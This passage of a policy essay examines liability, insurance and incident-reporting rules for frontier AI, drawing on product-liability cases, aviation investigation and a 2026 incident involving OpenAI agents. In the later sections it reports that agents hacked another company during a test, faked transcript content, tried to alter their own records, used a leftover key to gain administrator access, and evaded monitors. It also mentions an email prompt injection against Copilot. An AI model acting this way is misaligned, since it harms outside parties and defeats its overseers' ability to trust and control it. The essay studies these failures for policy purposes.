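The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child in the early 1960s. The court held that the drug's maker had to warn only of dangers it knew or could have known about when it sold the drug. It limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case without overruling it. This brought the law close to negligence, except that the company had to prove the information was unavailable, and the court expected the company to keep up with its field as an expert would.

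The asbestos companies' claim of ignorance deserved suspicion. In a 1935 letter, the president of one asbestos company told a lawyer at Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". If a court allows ignorance as a defence, it has to find evidence like this before it can reject a false claim. The rule in *Beshada* removes that need, but it also makes companies pay when they really did not know of the danger.

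### Whose knowledge counts?

The European Community adopted the defence in its first product liability directive in 1985. Britain's version applied unless a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission complained that this would let companies escape liability by being no worse than their competitors.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because no British court had yet read the law that way, but it said that a producer has to show that even the most advanced knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. Neither the producer's own ignorance nor the usual practice of its industry is an excuse. Knowledge counts only if it was accessible. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, argued that a European company could not ignore an American researcher's article in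 an international English-language journal, but might have an excuse for missing research by an academic in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese journal.

This test is much stricter than the one that excused Dr Graham. Some hospitals already stained their disinfectant to reveal leaks, so a producer that stored ampoules as Graham did might well have lost. The excuse for missing foreign research is also weaker now that anyone can find and translate papers online. However, a danger that one AI company has found and kept secret is probably not accessible to its competitors, so they could still use the defence.

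In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions between 1988 and 1991. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time no test could show which bags did. Mr Justice Burton ruled that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, so the infected bags were defective. He also rejected the defence, holding that it protects a producer only from unknown risks and that a producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product has to pay for the harm.

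Germany's highest civil court had reached a similar result in 1995, when a child was injured by an exploding mineral-water bottle that may have had a hairline crack too fine for the factory to detect. But in 1999 a court in Amsterdam allowed the defence for blood that had passed the available test but carried HIV. Later English judges have criticised Burton for refusing to consider, when he decided that the blood was defective, whether the authority could have avoided the risk.

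### Does a general warning make every AI failure a known risk?

AI developers and scientists often warn that frontier models can fail unpredictably. Someone injured by a model could therefore argue that its developer is in the same position as the blood authority, because the developer knew that some of the model's outputs would be harmful, could not tell which, and sold the product anyway.

This argument is strong for familiar failures such as invented legal citations, which developers know about just as doctors knew that some bags of blood carried hepatitis. It is much weaker for the model that became malicious after training on insecure code. A developer warned in early 2024 that AI might do something unexpected would not have known from that warning to connect insecure code with medical advice.

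It seems sensible for a warning to defeat the defence only if it describes the danger specifically enough for a developer to test for it or guard against it. If a warning as general as Downer's argument were enough, the defence would disappear for almost every complex technology, because that argument applies to all of them.

A claimant could also rely on the wording of European law, under which the test is whether the knowledge of the time would have allowed somebody to discover the defect. In early 2024, a developer could have discovered the malicious behaviour by asking its model about marriage or medicine. It would have needed a reason to ask, but no new theory or equipment. In the blood case, by contrast, there was no method of discovering the defect for part of the period.

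The defence will protect few AI developers if courts ask only whether a suitable method for finding the fault existed, because people can reveal many faults by asking the system the right question. It will protect more developers if courts also ask whether anyone had a reason to use the method, but it will then look more like negligence. The wording of the law favours the claimant. The developer's best argument is that the defence would have little purpose if courts asked only the first question.

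### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. But a substantially modified product legally counts as new, so major retraining could bring an older model under the new rules.

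Claimants have to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the developer can then try to disprove it. These rules could help people who cannot see inside a model, if they have suffered a loss that the directive covers.

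| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A home agent starts a fire that injures the resident | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes personal files that are expensive to recover | Yes |
| An agent loses a customer's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent destroys a company's files | No, because only individuals can claim and the files are for professional use |
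| A recruitment model discriminates against an applicant | No, unless it also causes a loss that the directive covers |

Other laws may still help in the last three cases. *Agents IA*, a French report by ActuIA (2026), shows why the financial exclusion matters. In October 2026, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that if they give an AI agent their login details, they will have to bear any losses it causes.

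The customer who took the dangerous dose suffered a personal injury, which the directive covers. But the developer might argue that the harm came from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the European Court of Justice rejected a similar claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, who was injured after following its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have been minutes. The new directive also excludes the content of media files and e-books. A model is easier to treat as a product than a newspaper column, because it is software and generates the advice itself, but courts will have to decide how far the exclusion goes.

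### Updates and later discoveries

A producer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. A developer cannot use this argument if the defect came from software or an update that it still controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that does not fix a known danger may have to pay for the resulting harm.

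The state-of-the-art defence remains available for updates, but continued control of the product makes it harder to use. According to the directive's recitals, the relevant knowledge is the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service. If researchers publicly report a new danger during that time, the company would struggle to argue that it should answer only for what people knew at launch.

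Under another recital, which covers products that can learn or gain new features after sale, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Claimants will probably cite this passage often. But it is part of the guidance on whether a product is defective and does not mention the defence, so it probably does not abolish the defence for AI.

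### Which countries exclude the defence?

A member state that already excludes the defence can continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion has to limit it to particular types of product, show that it serves the public interest, and normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could therefore try to exclude the defence for frontier AI while keeping it for other products.

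Among the states whose plans are public, only Finland intends to exclude the defence completely. The law firm Covington (2025), in a list updated in August 2026, names nine others that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Luxembourg excluded the defence under the 1985 directive but had made no publicly known progress on a new law by late summer.

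Finland and Sweden reached opposite conclusions about the defence. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026), a Finnish working group found only uncertain evidence that it helps innovation. Finland has done without the defence for decades, and the group found that this experience did not support fears that insurers would refuse to cover unknown risks or that small companies would abandon risky fields. The Swedish report argued that the defence helped keep insurance costs stable, and warned that in the worst case high-tech companies might not be able to get insurance without it.

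Finland's experience is better evidence than a prediction, but it comes mostly from ordinary products in a small market. Regulators can infer little from it about whether insurers would cover a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users.

Suomen Yrittäjät (2026), a federation of Finnish businesses, objects that the exclusion could put local software companies at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may be limited, because under EU rules on cross-border claims, the law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies if the product was on sale there. A Swedish developer that sells to Finns would therefore face the Finnish rule too.

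A country can also keep the defence and compensate victims through a separate scheme. Sweden's pharmaceutical insurance covers more than 99 per cent of medicines sold there, and it pays for harm from risks that nobody could have discovered. The directive allows similar schemes for people who cannot get compensation from a producer, preferably without public money. A levy on AI developers could finance one, although a flat levy would not reward companies for making their models safer.

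### Calls for stricter rules

The new directive does little for businesses that an AI agent attacks. It also applies only to products already on the market or in service, so a model still in testing may fall outside it. The Hugging Face incident involved both problems, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an internal test.

Some European politicians want to revive the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal and formally withdrew it that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The proposal would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link a developer's fault to the harm. It still required fault, so it would have helped people harmed by carelessness they could not prove more than people harmed by a careful developer's system.

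The issue divided the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and said, "We call it cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

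The phone charger comparison supports the new product directive more than it supports another law, because the directive will treat AI much like a charger. Van Sparrentak has a stronger case for extending liability to testing and development. Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, since the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not make them pay victims. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the parliament have pointed to gaps in the law after the recent incidents.

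In September 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, hoping to encourage companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability is a poor response to an epistemic accident, because the threat of prison cannot make people act on knowledge that nobody has.

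Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that American courts already have a suitable rule. A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for the damage however careful it was, because blasting is still very dangerous when done properly. Porcaro would treat advanced AI the same way, since no one can completely remove its risk to digital infrastructure.

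Strict liability for dangerous activities suits a test of hacking agents better than an ordinary chatbot, because courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities. The leading modern statement of the rule, by the American Law Institute, also requires a foreseeable risk of physical harm. A break-in that only copies data may not count as physical harm, and an entirely unsuspected danger may not count as foreseeable. The rule can therefore leave victims without compensation in the same cases that negligence law does.

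Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Rules based on what a model can do would leave out many small developers and could cover a model before its release. But they would not help someone harmed by following a chatbot's medical advice. They would also have to cover abilities that a company should have discovered, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by not testing its models.

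The law in this area is still unsettled. In September 2026, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

### Can insurance cover the cost?

Victims gain little from winning a case if the developer cannot pay. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the month after the *Beshada* ruling, and the trust that later took over its asbestos claims has paid most victims only a fraction of what their claims were worth. A company that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses also has less reason to prevent a catastrophe.

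Insurance can provide the money, but AI failures may be unusually hard to insure. Suppose a million customers each have a one-in-10,000 chance of suffering $100,000 of harm in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. But if all the customers use the same model, one hidden fault might harm everybody at once. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 each year, the insurer's average annual loss is still $10 million, but it would need $100 billion in the year the failure happened.

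Insurers can sometimes make companies safer by inspecting them and charging careless ones more. They can also make companies less safe, because insured companies lose less when something goes wrong. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that affect people other than the company's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't influence the company by abandoning an unreliable product.

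Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for the largest AI risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers, would cover a few large companies and could afford the expertise to inspect them. The law would stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the paper. Trout acknowledges that while some insurers have enforced safety standards, others have charged too little in order to win customers or encouraged paperwork instead of precautions.

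An insurer also has to decide what to charge. In its simplest form, the expected loss is

expected annual loss = number of events a year × average cost of an event

The insurer has to estimate both figures for every kind of event. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that nobody can list every kind of event for frontier AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An insurer that looks only at past losses will leave out the last two groups and charge too little.

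They propose having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely and how expensive each would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

If an AI company's past accidents cost $10 million a year on average, and underwriters give an imagined $10 billion disaster a one-in-100 chance each year, the disaster adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $110 million. The one-in-100 figure would be little more than an informed guess, but a scenario can describe the harm without explaining its cause. In 2024, a team that knew nothing about insecure code could have imagined a popular model giving dangerous medical advice to thousands of people.

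### Punitive damages for catastrophic risk

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for this uninsurable risk when a smaller, related accident happens, by adding punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. The punitive damages would depend on how much worse the accident could have been, and courts could award them even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

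Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe represents $1 billion of expected harm. But if the developer could pay no more than $100 billion, it would expect to pay only $10 million, so $990 million of the expected harm would not affect its decisions. To correct this through the smaller accident, a court would have to award

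$990 million ÷ 0.10 = $9.9 billion

in punitive damages. The developer would know before release that even a modest accident could be extremely expensive, which would give it a reason to reduce the larger risk.

The calculation depends on a probability that no one can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the award would be 100 times too high. A court would also estimate the probability just after an accident, when hindsight could make the catastrophe seem more likely than it was. And if the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, the developer would never pay the charge.

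US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in this example is 198 times the compensation. A tax or compulsory insurance premium could charge developers for the same risk before any accident, without implying that a careful company deserves punishment.

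### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must buy a limited amount of private insurance, and the law caps the industry's total liability. After a serious accident, operators give up many of the usual legal defences, so victims generally do not have to prove fault.

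The scheme now has two layers. Each site with a large reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors in the pool, this makes roughly $16 billion available. Congress can provide more if that is not enough, but victims have no guarantee that it will. The accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, far less than the limit.

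An AI version might require each of five developers to buy $1 billion of insurance and contribute up to $10 billion after any member's accident. Together these would provide $51 billion for an accident at one company. Because members would pay for one another's failures, each would have a reason to check the others' safety and share what it knew. The pool would also spread the cost of an epistemic accident across companies that may all have held the same false belief, instead of ruining the one whose model happened to fail first.

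The cap is harder to justify. It makes liability insurable, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it, so developers have less reason to prevent the largest disasters. In the EU, capping product liability would also require changing the law, because the new directive forbids member states from setting a cap.

A shared false belief could also weaken the pool. If an accident revealed a fault in one company's model, the others might find the same fault in their own models and have to withdraw them, losing much of their income just as their contributions became due. Five AI companies with similar products would be more vulnerable to this than the owners of 95 reactors with several different designs. The pool would therefore need either money set aside in advance or a government guarantee that the developers paid for while they were still earning money from their models.

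## How should failures be reported, investigated and learned from?

Besides paying the victims, somebody has to prevent the next failure by working out what went wrong and telling everyone who runs a similar system. Downer argues that epistemic accidents are especially instructive, because each one exposes a false belief that engineers can correct. Ignorance of a particular problem is therefore an excuse only the first time. Downer writes that if regulators overlooked soil organisms again and an engineered bacterium ruined the world's soils, that would not be an epistemic accident.

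People do not always learn the lesson, though. In a draft of the same paper, Downer assumes that the EPA changed its tests after the SDF20 affair, but admits in a footnote that he has not checked.

### How aviation collects its lessons

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

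Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of its rules if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

After an aircraft accident, countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Courts and prosecutors can still deal with blame in separate proceedings.

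Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct events without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. One recorder stores data such as speed and control positions, and another stores the sound in the cockpit. This evidence can still be lost. When a panel broke free from an Alaska Airlines 737 in 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. Nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident.

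Accident investigators can usually only recommend changes. In the United States, the FAA makes a recommendation binding by issuing an airworthiness directive, which forbids anyone to fly an affected aircraft that hasn't had a particular inspection or repair. A fault in one aircraft can then lead to repairs across the whole fleet, but only if the directive is broad enough. Before the Aloha accident, such a directive required inspection of only one pair of joints.

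### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator responsible for watching the road had been looking down, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. An inquiry concerned only with blame might have stopped there. The NTSB, which also investigates some road crashes, went on to examine the car's software and the company that tested it. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, summarises what the car did:

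| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg. It kept changing its mind about whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change made her earlier path unavailable for predicting where she would go |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classified her as "other", treated her as stationary and altered its course slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognised an emergency, but waited one second in case this was a false alarm |
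| 0.2 seconds before | It sounded an alarm. Uber had not designed it to brake hard once a crash was imminent |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

At 39 miles an hour, a car covers about 320 feet in 5.6 seconds, which is several times the distance it needs to stop. Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and its designers wrongly assumed that the operator would step in if the software failed. But operators regularly met jaywalkers during testing, and researchers had known for decades that people stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely requires intervention. Uber had nevertheless cut operators from two per car to one, and had no automated way of checking that they were alert. The loss of the path history is the fault most likely to have surprised a competent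 engineer, but a test with a pedestrian in the road could have revealed it.

Uber's cars had driven this circuit around 50,000 times. By the rule of three, 50,000 circuits without a death would show only that the death rate was probably below one per 17,000 circuits.

Macrae analysed 48 official, company and press documents about the crash and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Listing several sources is more useful than choosing a single cause, because a company that replaced the operator and changed nothing else would keep most of the risk. But Macrae built the framework from one crash, which he chose partly because the public evidence was detailed, so the framework cannot show how common each source is.

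The NTSB published its safety findings in 2019 without waiting for the criminal case to end. Prosecutors decided that year not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But the last step of the aviation process was missing. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require a safety assessment from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, but could not compel it to do so.

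### What AI developers have to report

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, but several laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government office. The table compares the main ones. The European deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice as published in July 2025.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Three kinds of actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The same as California's |
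| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent threats, law enforcement | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Nothing automatically | An anonymised yearly report from January 2027 | A yearly report |

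California's law covers four kinds of incident, according to the law firm O'Melveny: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and deception of the developer. An analysis for the California Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, defines an incident the same way.

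Suppose that in early 2024 a developer had fine-tuned an unreleased model on insecure code, happened to ask it about marriage, and been advised to use poison. Nobody was hurt, and the developer never released the model. This would have been very useful for every other developer to know, but none of these laws would have required an incident report, even if they had been in force. The American laws would not have applied because there was no injury and the model had not deceived its developer, and the European law would not have applied because there was no serious harm.

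The European code offers another route. Developers that sign it must update the report on a model that they give the AI Office if the report's explanation of why the risks are acceptable no longer holds. The code mentions near misses as one possible reason for an update. The AI Office might then learn of the surprise, but only if the developer recognised that it undermined the explanation. Other developers might still not hear of it.

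Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that California's law required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Three of the law's four reporting triggers require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought that whether the incident met each part of this fourth trigger was open to argument, and that the requirement of higher risk was the hardest to satisfy.

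On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, outside investigators reported that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own records and had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. This makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July, although the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's scoring system. The state had made its decision, at least for the time being, before it had the facts that a good report would contain, and Arnold and Llerena say that the purpose of reporting is to produce those facts.

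A duty to report the attack would have brought disclosure little sooner, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection. A report in late May, when staff first saw agents communicating without permission, would have been more valuable. But nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed by then, so no law with a harm threshold would have required one.

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it suggests monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would close the gap this incident exposed. But a list of triggers drawn from past accidents will tend to miss unexpected failures, because they may look quite different.

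Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on how much an event changes people's understanding of the risks. One practical version would require a report whenever an event contradicts a claim in the developer's own safety case. If a developer has claimed that its agents cannot communicate with one another, a single message between them would be reportable even if it did no damage. The developer would have little room to argue about whether the event was serious. But it might start making vaguer claims, so reviewers of the safety case would have to reject those.

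A broader duty could also produce more reports than the regulator can handle. Utilities were sending the American nuclear regulator about 2,000 event reports a year when the warning from Davis-Besse went unheeded. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer still dealing with an incident could send a short notice first, and a fuller report once the incident is over or officials ask for one. They would also let companies combine reports. The regulator would need staff to compare reports from different companies, since two reports that look trivial separately may describe the same false belief.

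It is hard to tell whether the present system does even what it was designed to do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports could mean that there have been no reportable incidents or that companies are not reporting them.

### The inquiries after the Hugging Face incident

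In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month (Sabin). California served its own at the end of September, around the time reports emerged of a wider Federal Trade Commission probe (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By early November, Delaware had also opened an investigation, a year after approving OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

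These officials can demand documents that OpenAI would prefer to keep private. But their main task is to find out whether the company broke the law, and they may keep the evidence confidential for years while they investigate. A finding that OpenAI broke no law would not help other developers avoid a similar incident.

OpenAI's own account is more useful for that purpose. The company found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with apparently impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced this kind of behaviour. Other developers can act on both findings, for instance by removing impossible tasks or rewarding models for reporting that they are stuck.

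The company could not credibly settle whether its own managers had acted reasonably. It wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. It also had lawsuits and official investigations to consider when choosing its words.

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not fill this gap because they had agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its planned repairs. On 28 July, the day before it reached this agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Comparing the inquiry with that proposal, which is described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, shows what a voluntary arrangement can leave out.

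| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and said its own researchers could not use either |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
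| Searches of the training data for earlier examples | No such search; the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would work | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators' report discloses that OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which they already had. They substantially revised their findings after each return visit, so the public would have had a poorer account if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days.

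The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

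OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that, except where noted, nothing the company removed was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged in a footnote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The NTSB does not have this problem because it can investigate without a company's invitation.

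### Candour and liability

People speak less freely to an investigator if what they say could later get them sued or fired. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood during the inquiry. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Whoever is right, employees elsewhere may now be more cautious. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or managers, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators, which is another reason to have an official body investigate.

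A legislature could encourage candour in three main ways, and each protects something different. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records and several patients miss urgent treatment. A month earlier, the agent had nearly done the same thing at another hospital. An engineer at the developer wrote a memo at the time warning that the limit on deletions was not working.

Privilege would stop the patients' lawyers from using what the engineer told a safety investigator after the accident. American law already bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, although the factual material the agency's investigators gather is generally available. A company could try to hide embarrassing documents by handing them to the investigator, so the law should protect only statements and analysis created for the inquiry. The patients could still use the engineer's memo, because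 it existed before the inquiry.

A safe harbour would spare the developer a penalty for the first hospital's near miss if the developer had reported it promptly. A prompt report might have led somebody to repair the limit before any patient was harmed. NASA's scheme gives pilots this kind of protection, but a company has more opportunity to abuse it, for example by reporting a known fault every month and never fixing the fault. A safe harbour should expire if the developer does not make the repair, and it should not affect the patients' right to compensation.

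Separate inquiries would let a safety body and a prosecutor investigate the same accident with different powers. The prosecutor could obtain a memo or question an engineer independently, but could not simply take over the safety body's interviews. Running two inquiries costs more, and witnesses may still refuse to talk if they expect a prosecution. But separate inquiries let the public learn about Uber's software long before the criminal case ended.

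For frontier AI, the most important of these measures seems to be a permanent safety body with the power to demand evidence, because the others would achieve little if a company could decide what investigators see. Privilege for interviews and a safe harbour for harmless near misses would then give people a reason to cooperate. The strongest objection is that injured people already struggle to prove what a developer knew, and any privilege could make this harder. Leaving older records open to them answers most of it.

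The liability rule also affects how willing a developer is to disclose what it knew. In a negligence case, an admission that somebody knew of the danger can decide the outcome. Under strict liability without a state-of-the-art defence, the developer pays for a defect whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has less to lose by admitting that it did. It may still withhold information to deny that there was a defect or to avoid punitive damages.

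### Do lessons carry over to the next model?

Downer credits aviation's safety record to careful investigation over tens of millions of flights and to what he calls *innovative restraint*. Manufacturers kept the same basic jetliner design for decades, so lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next. He doubts that builders of newer and less stable technologies can match that record without a similar history.

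AI is widely used, but developers often replace a model within months, before anyone has had time to understand its failures. If the next model is different enough, what investigators learned about the old one may not apply to it.

Some failures persist. OpenAI points to a game-playing program from about a decade ago that circled a racecourse collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026 when they tried to cheat on a test instead of solving it. According to The Decoder, METR recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so the problem is not confined to one company or model. During the Hugging Face incident, a model from a newer family found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access to an internal service, according to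 Sabin. Emergent misalignment has also appeared in several companies' models.

The evidence on fixes is less encouraging. OpenAI says it had invested significantly in finding and closing off ways for its models to cheat in training, yet the cheating it observed became more complex as the models improved. The repairs in early July closed particular routes to the internet, but the agents still tended to look for a way to reach it.

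Safeguards around a model may last longer than repairs to the model itself, because staff can apply them to its successor. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But the test was based on one incident, and a more capable model might get round the same safeguards. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors.

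OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have raised the alarm a day before the breach also calls for some caution. The company says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the monitors it tested had benefited from that work, they succeeded partly because of hindsight. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had not studied.

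Lessons therefore seem to last longer when they describe a kind of behaviour, a training method or a company's procedures rather than one exploit. For example, the lesson that agents given impossible tasks may look for a way to cheat is likely to be useful for the next model. Correcting one setting in one piece of software protects everyone who uses that software, but does little to help them predict what the next model will try.

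AI developers can test every new model on reconstructions of past incidents, whereas aircraft makers cannot crash every new aircraft to check whether an old fault has returned. A regulator could keep a shared collection of these reconstructions and require developers to run them before release and after major updates. Some should stay secret, because a model trained on accounts of an incident may recognise the test. Even a good collection would only show whether old failures had returned, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

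### What an investigator needs

Investigating and learning from failures depends on records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reports are not enough to explain what an agent did, because they rely mostly on public information. In one of its examples, testers hid instructions in an email and got Microsoft's Copilot to reveal a user's sensitive information. Someone who saw only the leaked data could not tell whether the cause was a flaw in the model, the malicious email or excessive access to files.

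| Record | What it can show | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
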